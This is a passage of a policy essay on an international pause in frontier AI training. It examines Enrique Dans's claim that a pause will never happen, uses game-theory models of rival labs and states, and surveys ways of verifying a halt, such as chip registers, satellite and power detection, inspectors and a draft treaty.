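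Investors would probably respond to a pause too. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest computing cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion, but in a scenario where AI progress is disappointing, spending levels off at about $30 billion. A long pause might have a similar effect, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training runs they could not start. Hassabis's worry about random actors also applies without a pause, because the group of leading developers has been growing.

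The parties could also lift the limit in stages, so that developers could not use all the accumulated hardware at once. They might first allow training runs twice as large as before, examine the resulting models, and then double the limit again. This would resemble the waiting periods and capability limits that AI companies proposed later in 2026. Someone would have to decide at each stage whether the latest models were safe enough to raise the limit again.

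## Enrique Dans's argument that a pause will never happen

Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain, thinks a pause would be a good idea but expects that it will never happen. His article *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea* (Dans, 2026) responded to Anthropic's essay in the month the essay appeared. His objection is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave.

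Dans begins with Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI in 2023, which he says was followed by no moratorium, no slowdown, and not even a first step towards international consensus. Investment shot up instead. Dans believes Hinton was asking for a moratorium, but Hinton rejected one that year. Dans then points to what he considers a contradiction in Anthropic's position. Dario Amodei argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that advanced AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Dans asks what incentive people have to stop if they really believe that.

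His remaining premises are about why it is hard to stop everyone at once. The field had relatively few actors in 2023 and now has hundreds of companies, as well as open projects, state laboratories and governments that treat AI as a strategic asset. Governments could regulate nuclear energy because it needs huge plants and scarce materials that are fairly easy to trace, but Dans thinks AI is much more like software. He notes that Anthropic itself admits training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Finally, a pause works only if everybody stops, and each actor always does better by carrying on. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after a puzzle in which each of two arrested suspects gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither talks than if both do.

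### The six months after the letter

The pause that the 2023 signatories asked for would have lasted until at least late September of that year. Google ignored the request most openly. On 10 May, Google (2023) announced its language model PaLM 2 and said that the next model, Gemini, was "still in training". It published Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December. *Compute-intensive models*, a dataset from Epoch AI, lists an estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Ultra's training, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. If Google was already training Ultra in May, it was doing what the signatories had asked it not to do.

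OpenAI's case is less clear. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman denied it was training GPT-5 at an MIT event in April, where he was correcting an earlier version of the letter. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records him telling a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, a period that ran to mid-November.

If OpenAI's account is true, the company the signatories had most clearly in mind came close to doing what they wanted, though for its own reasons. It made no promise, and nobody outside the company could check. OpenAI also kept building on top of GPT-4. *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Altman said at MIT that this work raised safety issues the signatories had left out entirely.

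Altman told the senators that audits, safety standards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) mattered more than a date, and asked whether the labs would pause for another six months when the first six ended. His objection was not that rivals would overtake OpenAI. He rejected what he called a "calendar clock pause" but expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would really need to stop. He risked nothing by saying this, but the head of the leading lab had publicly accepted that there could be grounds for stopping, which fits poorly with the idea that continuing always looks better.

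Dans is right that there was no pause and that competition grew. Most of the industry sped up. In October 2023, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* described the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun" and reported that Meta and Amazon were moving resources into the race. Investment also grew. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by the time of the letter, according to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, whereas Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

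### What the letter did change

The letter could have had an effect without bringing about a pause, and its organisers had hoped for other effects. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had feared being called Luddites. He was pleased with the Senate hearings and with a recent poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

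One should be a little careful with this account, because anyone whose main demand has failed has a reason to say it was never the point. But other people confirm it. Few of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned had hoped for an actual pause. Fortune (2023) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who guessed in March 2023 that the letter was probably meant as a conversation starter. It also reports that Elon Musk had not thought anyone would agree to a pause.

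Governments did take up the discussion. At the May hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported the six-month moratorium. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He cared less about stopping a particular training run than about stopping companies from releasing a product to a hundred million people without any outside review. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the letter within days to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. In November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

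It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT was a few months old, GPT-4 was newer still, and Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk came in the same spring. Politicians might well have held hearings and summits anyway. None of these events stopped a training run, but the Bletchley declaration is at least a first step towards the international consensus that Dans says never came. Elsewhere in his post, he concedes that calls for a pause are interesting, "even necessary", because they make people discuss risks that many would prefer to ignore.

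The record is also weaker evidence about the 2026 proposal than Dans assumes. In 2023 the labs had at most a week's notice, no agreed limit on computation and no way to check on each other. The failure of a pause under those conditions is good reason to doubt that an open letter can produce one, but much weaker reason to doubt a pause that governments and companies have spent some years preparing.

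### The benefits as a reason to continue

The answer to Dans's question about incentives is that a pause postpones the benefits of AI without cancelling them. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a strong reason to want it soon, since people will die while they wait, but an equally strong reason not to wreck the project through carelessness. A person can therefore expect very large benefits from AI and still want to stop for a while, and Amodei does not contradict himself when he says that AI is both promising and dangerous.

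The premise is stronger, though, as a claim about companies. A company that continues gets the profits, and gets them early, while most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. As Dickens argues, the temptation to continue also grows when models become more valuable. Someone at a frontier lab might sincerely believe a delay would benefit the world and still find that the investors, the employees with shares and the customers all want the next model.

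### More companies, but few at the frontier

The number of companies that use or adapt AI matters little to a pause, because only those able to train the most capable models would have to stop. Altman told the senators that many people would develop models but relatively few could do so at the frontier. He wanted regulation to fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and to leave start-ups and independent researchers alone. Most of the hundreds of companies and thousands of researchers in Dans's post belong to the groups Altman wanted to spare.

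But the leading group has grown too, reaching seven companies by mid-2025, and passing GPT-4's training compute has become cheap enough that many companies can raise the money. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and quotes Amodei as saying that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Each additional company makes agreement harder. Suppose each leading company has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are willing is then 73 per cent with three companies (0.9^3), 48 per cent with seven, and 12 per cent with twenty. Real companies watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent, and a government could compel a reluctant one. Even so, Dans is right that a pause is harder to agree on when more companies are involved, and delay makes the problem worse.

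### Software that needs a power station

A finished model does behave like software, because its weights are a file that anyone who obtains it can copy and run on suitable machines. If a pause were meant to stop people from using existing models, the comparison with reactors would fail.

Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires enormous plants and scarce equipment, the features that Dans thinks made nuclear energy governable. Epoch AI reported that companies were discussing data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI calculated that such campuses could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's. Tegmark told Albergotti that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the sites are large enough to detect from space.

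Dans also writes that the resources needed to take part in a secret race are becoming more accessible. He is right about any fixed level of ability, which costs less to reach over time, but not about the frontier, where the cost of a leading model has been rising. Tegmark worries about the falling cost. When Albergotti asked whether the trend towards small, efficient models reassured him, Tegmark compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase and pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

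So AI resembles a reactor while a company is training a frontier model, and software once training is over. A pause on training applies to the first stage, when governments have something large to observe. But an inspector who can see a building from space still cannot tell what the computers inside are calculating, which is the difficulty Anthropic was referring to in its remark about missile silos.

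### Two rival labs

Dans bases his argument mainly on the prisoner's dilemma. If he is right that each actor always does better by continuing, a voluntary pause is impossible even among a few companies whose data centres everyone can see. But whether the dilemma exists depends on what the actors stand to gain or lose, and he does not say what that is.

Suppose two labs each decide whether to stop or continue. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. If both labs stop, each gets 4, because they can still sell their existing products and resume the work later. If only one continues and all goes well, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both continue and all goes well, they share the market and get 5 each. But whenever at least one lab continues, people may lose control of what it builds, and then each lab loses 20, even if it had stopped.

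Let *p* be the chance of losing control if one lab continues alone, and *q* the chance if both continue. It makes sense for *q* to be higher, since two labs in a race have less time to be careful. Each lab can then expect the following on average:

| What happens | Expected result for the lab | *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The lab continues and its rival stops | 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p* | 7 | 1 |
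| Both continue | 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 5 − 25*q* | 0 | −5 |
| The lab stops and its rival continues | −20*p* | −2 | −6 |

With the lower risks, Dans is right, because the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival stops, the lab gets 7 by continuing and only 4 by stopping. If the rival continues, the lab gets 0 by continuing and −2 by stopping. Continuing is better either way, so both labs continue and each gets 0, although each would have got 4 if both had stopped.

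With the higher risks, a lab whose rival has stopped gets 4 by stopping too and only 1 by continuing. It has no wish to cheat, because the danger from its own work now outweighs the prize. Game theorists call this an assurance game: each side wants to cooperate as long as it is sure that the other will. The change comes where continuing alone is worth exactly as much as stopping together, so that

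10 − 30*p* = 4, which gives *p* = 0.2.

Even in an assurance game, both labs may keep racing for years while each wishes that both would stop. If its rival continues, a lab loses 5 by continuing and 6 by stopping, so neither lab wants to be the only one that stops. From outside, this looks just like a prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason we cannot tell from the record since 2023 which of the two games the labs are playing.

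If racing is much more dangerous than working alone, a lab might stop by itself. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, each lab expects −7.5 if both continue, while a lab that stops alone expects −6. Stopping is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Today's labs do not act as if they saw the risks this way, but the example shows that continuing is not always the better choice.

### What the labs believe about the risk

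In this model, the labs act on the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is. An essay in Time (2023), which argues that AI is not an arms race, cites its author's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half of them thought that high-level machine intelligence, if built, had at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If the two labs believed the chance was 10 per cent, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would have to believe it was above 20 per cent to get out.

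Many people think the risk is far lower. Reason lists predictions of nuclear war, famine and mass extinction that did not come true, and argues that companies should learn by trial and error because nobody can foresee how a new technology will fail. A lab that shares this view of the risk will continue whatever its rival does. The rival will then continue too, even if it is very worried, because its payoff is −5 if it continues and −6 if it pauses alone.

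If continuing alone were worth 20 instead of 10 in the model, the labs would need to believe the risk was above 40 per cent before stopping together became attractive. This supports Dans's claim that larger rewards make agreement harder. But a more powerful technology would probably also do more damage if it went wrong, and people would have more to look forward to after a pause. If every number in the model doubled, the threshold would still be 20 per cent.

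Governments may weigh the payoffs differently from companies. A lab can lose at most everything it owns, but a government also has to count the harm to its citizens. If the loss is 50 instead of 20, stopping together becomes the better choice once the risk passes 10 per cent. Two governments could therefore want a joint pause even when both of their leading companies would prefer to cheat.

### What a conditional promise can do

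Anthropic's promise to stop if its rivals verifiably stop fits an assurance game well. A lab that makes such a promise will want to keep it, because it gets 4 if both labs stop and 1 if it cheats. Its rival therefore has no reason to fear betrayal, and does not need to be certain that the lab will stop. If the rival believes that the lab will stop with probability *r*, it expects 4*r* − 6(1 − *r*) from stopping and *r* − 5(1 − *r*) from continuing, so stopping is better once *r* is above 25 per cent.

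The labs need much more confidence in each other when the risk is only just high enough to make stopping together better than cheating. With *p* = 0.21 and *q* = 0.31, a lab should stop only if it is about 83 per cent sure that its rival will too. A vague promise might be enough for two very frightened labs, but labs that are only fairly worried would want proof.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise achieves nothing by itself. Once the rival has stopped, the lab that made the promise gets a payoff of 7 for breaking it and 4 for keeping it. The rival knows this and does not stop, so the promise is never tested.

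Something has to make cheating less attractive. A penalty worth more than 3 would bring the cheater's 7 below 4. A law that forced each lab to copy the other would also work, since each would then be choosing between stopping together for 4 and continuing together for 0. Quick discovery helps too. Suppose the results build up evenly over the pause and a betrayed lab resumes work as soon as it notices. A cheater caught halfway gets half of 7 and then half of 0, for a total of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would have got by keeping its word.

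Anthropic's essay describes the incentive to "defect quietly" as enormous, because whoever continues development during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic therefore seems to agree with Dans that a promise alone would fail, which explains why it made its own depend on verification. It disagrees with him about whether anyone can build the systems that would change the incentives.

### States that will not commit

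Milton Mueller, co-founder of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, thinks better verification would not solve the problem, an argument the project repeated in its response to Anthropic. He argues that an effective moratorium needs every government and every computer firm to take part, and some of them do not want to pause. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union are unlikely to trust each other enough, or to let foreigners inspect their most advanced software and hardware. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a large and powerful state to comply.

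The project also draws on its own experience of trying to help create a neutral international organisation to establish who was behind cyberattacks. The people involved knew what such a body would have to do, but they could not get rival states to commit to it. The project concludes that an institution is unlikely to come into being if it requires states to share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage.

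This argument is better than Dans's in explaining why technical progress on verification might change nothing. But it requires every firm and every government to take part, which is more than a pause needs. Anthropic's essay calls for multiple well-resourced labs in multiple countries, and most governments have no frontier lab to stop. The point about enforcement also applies to every arms treaty between great powers, and some of those have worked for a long time. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the essay cites as a precedent, had no outside enforcer. Each side complied because the other would otherwise have left. The treaty removed a whole class of missiles and lasted from 1987 until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

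Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, is more sympathetic to Anthropic but reaches a similar conclusion. His article *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, which first appeared on Channel NewsAsia on 22 June 2026, calls a pause "structurally unlikely". He argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons works against the proposal. Arms control succeeded by managing the deployment of weapons, without pausing physics research. It also rested on a balance of power that gave each side an interest in complying. Because AI is now central to the rivalry between the United States and China, he thinks compliance would be "strategically irrational" for both.

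Dans oversimplifies the history a little. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and tests are part of developing a weapon. A limit on training runs would resemble a test ban more than a ban on physics, since researchers could keep studying AI without building larger models. As for irrationality, the model of the two labs applies equally well to two states. Complying is irrational if both countries' leaders think the risk is small and the prize large, but it may become rational if they are frightened enough.

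Tegmark thinks that they will. He told Albergotti that American lobbyists exaggerate the problem of China to prevent regulation. He argued that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than the United States had, and that the Communist Party would be terrified of a company building a superintelligence and overthrowing it. Each government could therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, then negotiate with the others. This reasoning applies to governments that share his view of the danger. In May 2023, American politicians were mostly worried about falling behind other countries. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Altman told the same hearing that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress, according to Tech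 Policy Press.

By 2026 the leading labs had also become useful to governments in ways that make stopping harder. Hahn mentions a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed engineers in the US National Security Agency to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The report was published on the same day as Anthropic's essay. A government that relies on a company's newest model for such operations will be reluctant to let that company stop developing new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, describes Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

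### Whether other countries would catch up

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable system.

Later events support the claim about six months. Google, with some of the best researchers and the largest computing resources in the world, published Gemini 1.0 Ultra almost nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A rival with fewer resources would probably have needed longer. A six-month pause would have narrowed the leaders' advantage without ending it, so the fear of China was a weak reason to reject that particular request.

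The answer does not work for a long pause. Favaro and Clark gave no length for theirs, and a pause of several years would give plenty of time to any capable state that stayed outside it. China would have to join such a pause from the beginning, so the arguments of Mueller and Hahn apply fully to it. The institute's other claim, that nobody wins, assumes that everyone sees the risk as the institute does. A government that expects to keep control of its AI will think it can win.

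### Whether "never" follows

Dans gives good reasons to expect that companies will not stop voluntarily while they hold their current beliefs and cannot check on each other. His claim that a pause will never happen also requires that neither condition will change, which he doesn't try to show. Hahn, who sees most of the same obstacles, says only that a pause is unlikely.

Three years without a pause is too short a record to show that one will never happen. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional first guess about events that have not happened yet, puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without it. After three years, that is one in five. This is surely too high, because the rule doesn't account for the incentives Dans describes, but it means his conclusion has to rest on those incentives rather than on the record.

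The incentives can change quickly. A serious accident could raise the labs' estimate of the risk within a week, and a reliable method of inspection would reduce what a lab could gain by cheating. Agencia SINC's *Las grandes compañías de IA quieren echar el freno* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said they favoured slowing down, though saying this is much easier than actually slowing down.

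Governments can also act without waiting for the companies to agree. In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the ban as a precedent because he thought it proved that people can pause AI, although he found the reasons for it foolish. Hahn describes what seems to be the same order as suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and he sees it as a sign of the rivalry that makes a joint pause unlikely. Both readings are reasonable. The order shows that a government can restrict a frontier model at short notice, but it concerned access to a finished model and did not require anything of other countries.

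Dans's claim that a pause will never happen is most convincing for a worldwide, voluntary pause of several years. It is much less convincing for a pause of a few months by the handful of leading companies, especially if their governments insist on it. Dans does not distinguish between the two because he assumes that a pause works only if everybody stops. A short pause can work without that, judging by the nine months that Google needed.

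Dans's prediction may also affect whether a pause happens. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab continues whatever it expects its rival to do. In an assurance game, its choice depends on that expectation. With the higher risks in the model, two labs will both stop if each sees a 30 per cent chance of the other stopping, but both will continue if each sees a 20 per cent chance. Tegmark complained in 2023 of a "disturbing defeatism" among people who called superintelligence inevitable. If the labs are already frightened enough to want a joint pause, persuading them that it will never happen could prevent it.

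## How developers could check that others had stopped

Whether a lab expects its rivals to stop depends partly on what it can find out about them, and the same is true of governments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the data that enters and leaves data centres, quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI work, because China might not pause too. The 2023 letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it, whereas Anthropic's essay puts a means of checking first. That order makes political sense because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

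### Noticing a breach and confirming a halt

Detectability is the chance that somebody notices a breach. Verifiability is stronger, because it means each party can confirm that the others are complying. A satellite with a fair chance of spotting a secret data centre makes a breach detectable, but it does not make compliance verifiable, because a satellite that finds nothing may have missed one.

Favaro and Clark wrote that even detectability is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose inputs, so a company that owns chips and uses a lot of electricity may be training a new model or just answering customers' questions with an old one. A party that could gain a larger lead by cheating will also accept a higher risk of being detected.

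*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) breaks the problem into three tasks. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) Inspectors have to make sure that known chips aren't used for anything forbidden, keep track of new chips as factories produce them, and find any hidden chips. Failure at any one of these could be enough to allow a secret training run.

### Counting and locating chips

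Counting chips is a sensible place to start because a frontier training run needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could enter each new chip in a register at the factory and track it to the data centre where its owner installs it. Ansari (2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and classes registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

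Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows which company owns a chip may still not know where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the total.

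A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. More servers elsewhere narrow down the position. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as the secret key with which the chip signs its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The method also gives no information about chips that never take part.

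### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 H100s, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

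Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to look at each one. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity too.

Whether this limit matters depends on what a small facility could achieve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that auditors could apply to a cloud provider's records to work out how much computation each customer has used:

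compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At 50 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of these chips would need about seven weeks to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and about three years to match that of Grok-3, the largest run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. With 1,000 chips, matching GPT-4 would take 16 months and matching Grok-3 nearly 30 years. A single facility too small for satellites to recognise therefore could not have kept up with the frontier of 2025 with that year's methods.

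This is reassuring, but less so each year. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and developers can increasingly combine small facilities. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also note that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

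### Checking what known chips are computing

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users), because inference would continue during a pause.

Electricity use gives some indication of whether a developer is training, because large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that power readings would probably not be enough to expose a state trying to hide its training. In a newer and more encouraging experiment, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while idle, training and running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that anything else would look abnormal. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained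 training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it.

The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. An inspector would notice that mistake at once, but a corrupt recording could undermine the check. Someone would also have to show that the method works in a data centre where tens of thousands of chips run together.

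Network traffic is another source of evidence, because chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that send text to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections with each other but only a slow one to everything outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need access to the cables but would not have to read anyone's code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would record traffic entering and leaving a data centre for later checking. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

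The chips could also record their own use. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and software can access them, so an inspector cannot rely on them against a determined owner. Several researchers propose keeping the count on a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari says this still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough data centres have such chips. A pause that required them could hardly begin before 2032. But Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

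A developer could instead declare all the work its chips have done and let inspectors check samples. During an approved training run, it would save copies of the model at regular intervals and keep a record of the training data. An inspector would take one copy, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the next copy. If the declared work accounted for nearly all the time the chips had been available, too little time would remain for a secret run. However, the inspector would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

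If none of these checks is convincing, the owner can switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. Confirming this is much simpler than working out what a running chip is doing, but switching the chips off would also end the companies' income from existing products.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

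Visiting inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras, all without new technology. Ansari rates inspections as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More ambitious audits would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but these are not yet feasible.

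Whistleblowers can reveal plans and ideas that no sensor would pick up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes them among 28 possible ways to check limits on research, along with search warrants and reviews of training code. They are most useful when many people know about a project. If each of 200 insiders independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With 20 insiders, it would be about 18 per cent. If AI takes over more of the work of building AI, as Anthropic's data suggest, a secret project will need fewer human insiders. A report can also be mistaken or malicious, so it would justify inspecting a site but would not prove a breach.

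The table below follows Ansari's ratings where they cover the method:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who received each new chip, and where it went | Chips sold earlier; what any chip computes | Near-term |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that do not take part | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
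| Satellites and electricity records | Large facilities | Most facilities below about 10 megawatts; what the computers calculate | Usable now for large sites |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip's power use fits its declared work | Undeclared chips | Successful experiment |
| Secure counters on chips | How much computation a chip has done | Undeclared chips | Needs research |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the developer's records are true | Undeclared chips | Needs research |
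| Inspectors | How many chips a site has, and whether they are switched on | Undeclared sites; much of what happens between visits | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Projects with very few insiders | Long used in other fields |

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines nearly all these methods. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want a halt that could last for decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries.

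The draft sets its limits by training compute. A developer could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. The upper limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, so a company could not get round the ban by endlessly extending an old model.

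Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce every chip transfer two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated workloads. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

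Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with faster, less precise arithmetic. But investigators might overlook much larger groups. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it is uncertain whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The low limit keeps permitted models well away from the frontier, but it is much harder to verify than a ban on runs the size of today's largest.

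They have good reason to set it so low. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

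The Internet Governance Project objects that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The draft partly supports this objection. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Readers who doubt that anyone will soon build a superintelligence will not think the risk of misuse is worth accepting.

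A country that suspected a secret site elsewhere could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Whistleblowers could claim asylum, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would not bind them. However, the treaty's executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their intelligence services, but the other country could not confirm its suspicion.

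Anthropic's essay describes systems that would let developers verify each other's conduct. A developer can open its own data centres and publish its records, but it cannot search someone else's building, force a chip factory to keep a register or grant asylum to a foreign engineer. Companies could build some of the tools, but most of the measures in this draft need governments.

### The missile treaty

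The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the essay's precedent for verification, covered land-based missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had to count physical things, namely missiles, launchers, and the sites that made or held them.

The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at designated former production sites. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could continuously watch the perimeter and gates, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it. They were not allowed inside the vehicles or the sites, so each country could protect its other secrets.

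This worked because a missile cannot be smaller than a certain size, but a finished AI model can be sent out of a data centre over a cable. Weighing trucks might help inspectors count the chips going in, but it would not show how the chips were used afterwards. Finding one banned missile was also enough to prove a breach, whereas finding chips would not be, because a pause on training would forbid only one use of them.

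The two governments also had a long time to prepare. They began talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969, and in their 1972 agreement they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of checking. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. AI negotiators might save some years by borrowing from these agreements, but they would still need new instruments for looking inside data centres.

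Inspections of civilian nuclear facilities are a closer parallel, because uranium, like an AI chip, has both permitted and forbidden uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A seal shows that somebody has opened a container, though it does not stop them. Ansari argues that AI hardware should likewise reveal tampering even where engineers cannot prevent it, which is a more realistic aim than an unbreakable chip.

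### How likely detection must be

Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. In the earlier example of two labs in a prisoner's dilemma, honest stopping was worth 4 to each lab, and continuing in secret while the other stopped was worth 7. Suppose that a lab which is caught gets 0. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 7(1 − *d*) on average, and it stops paying when

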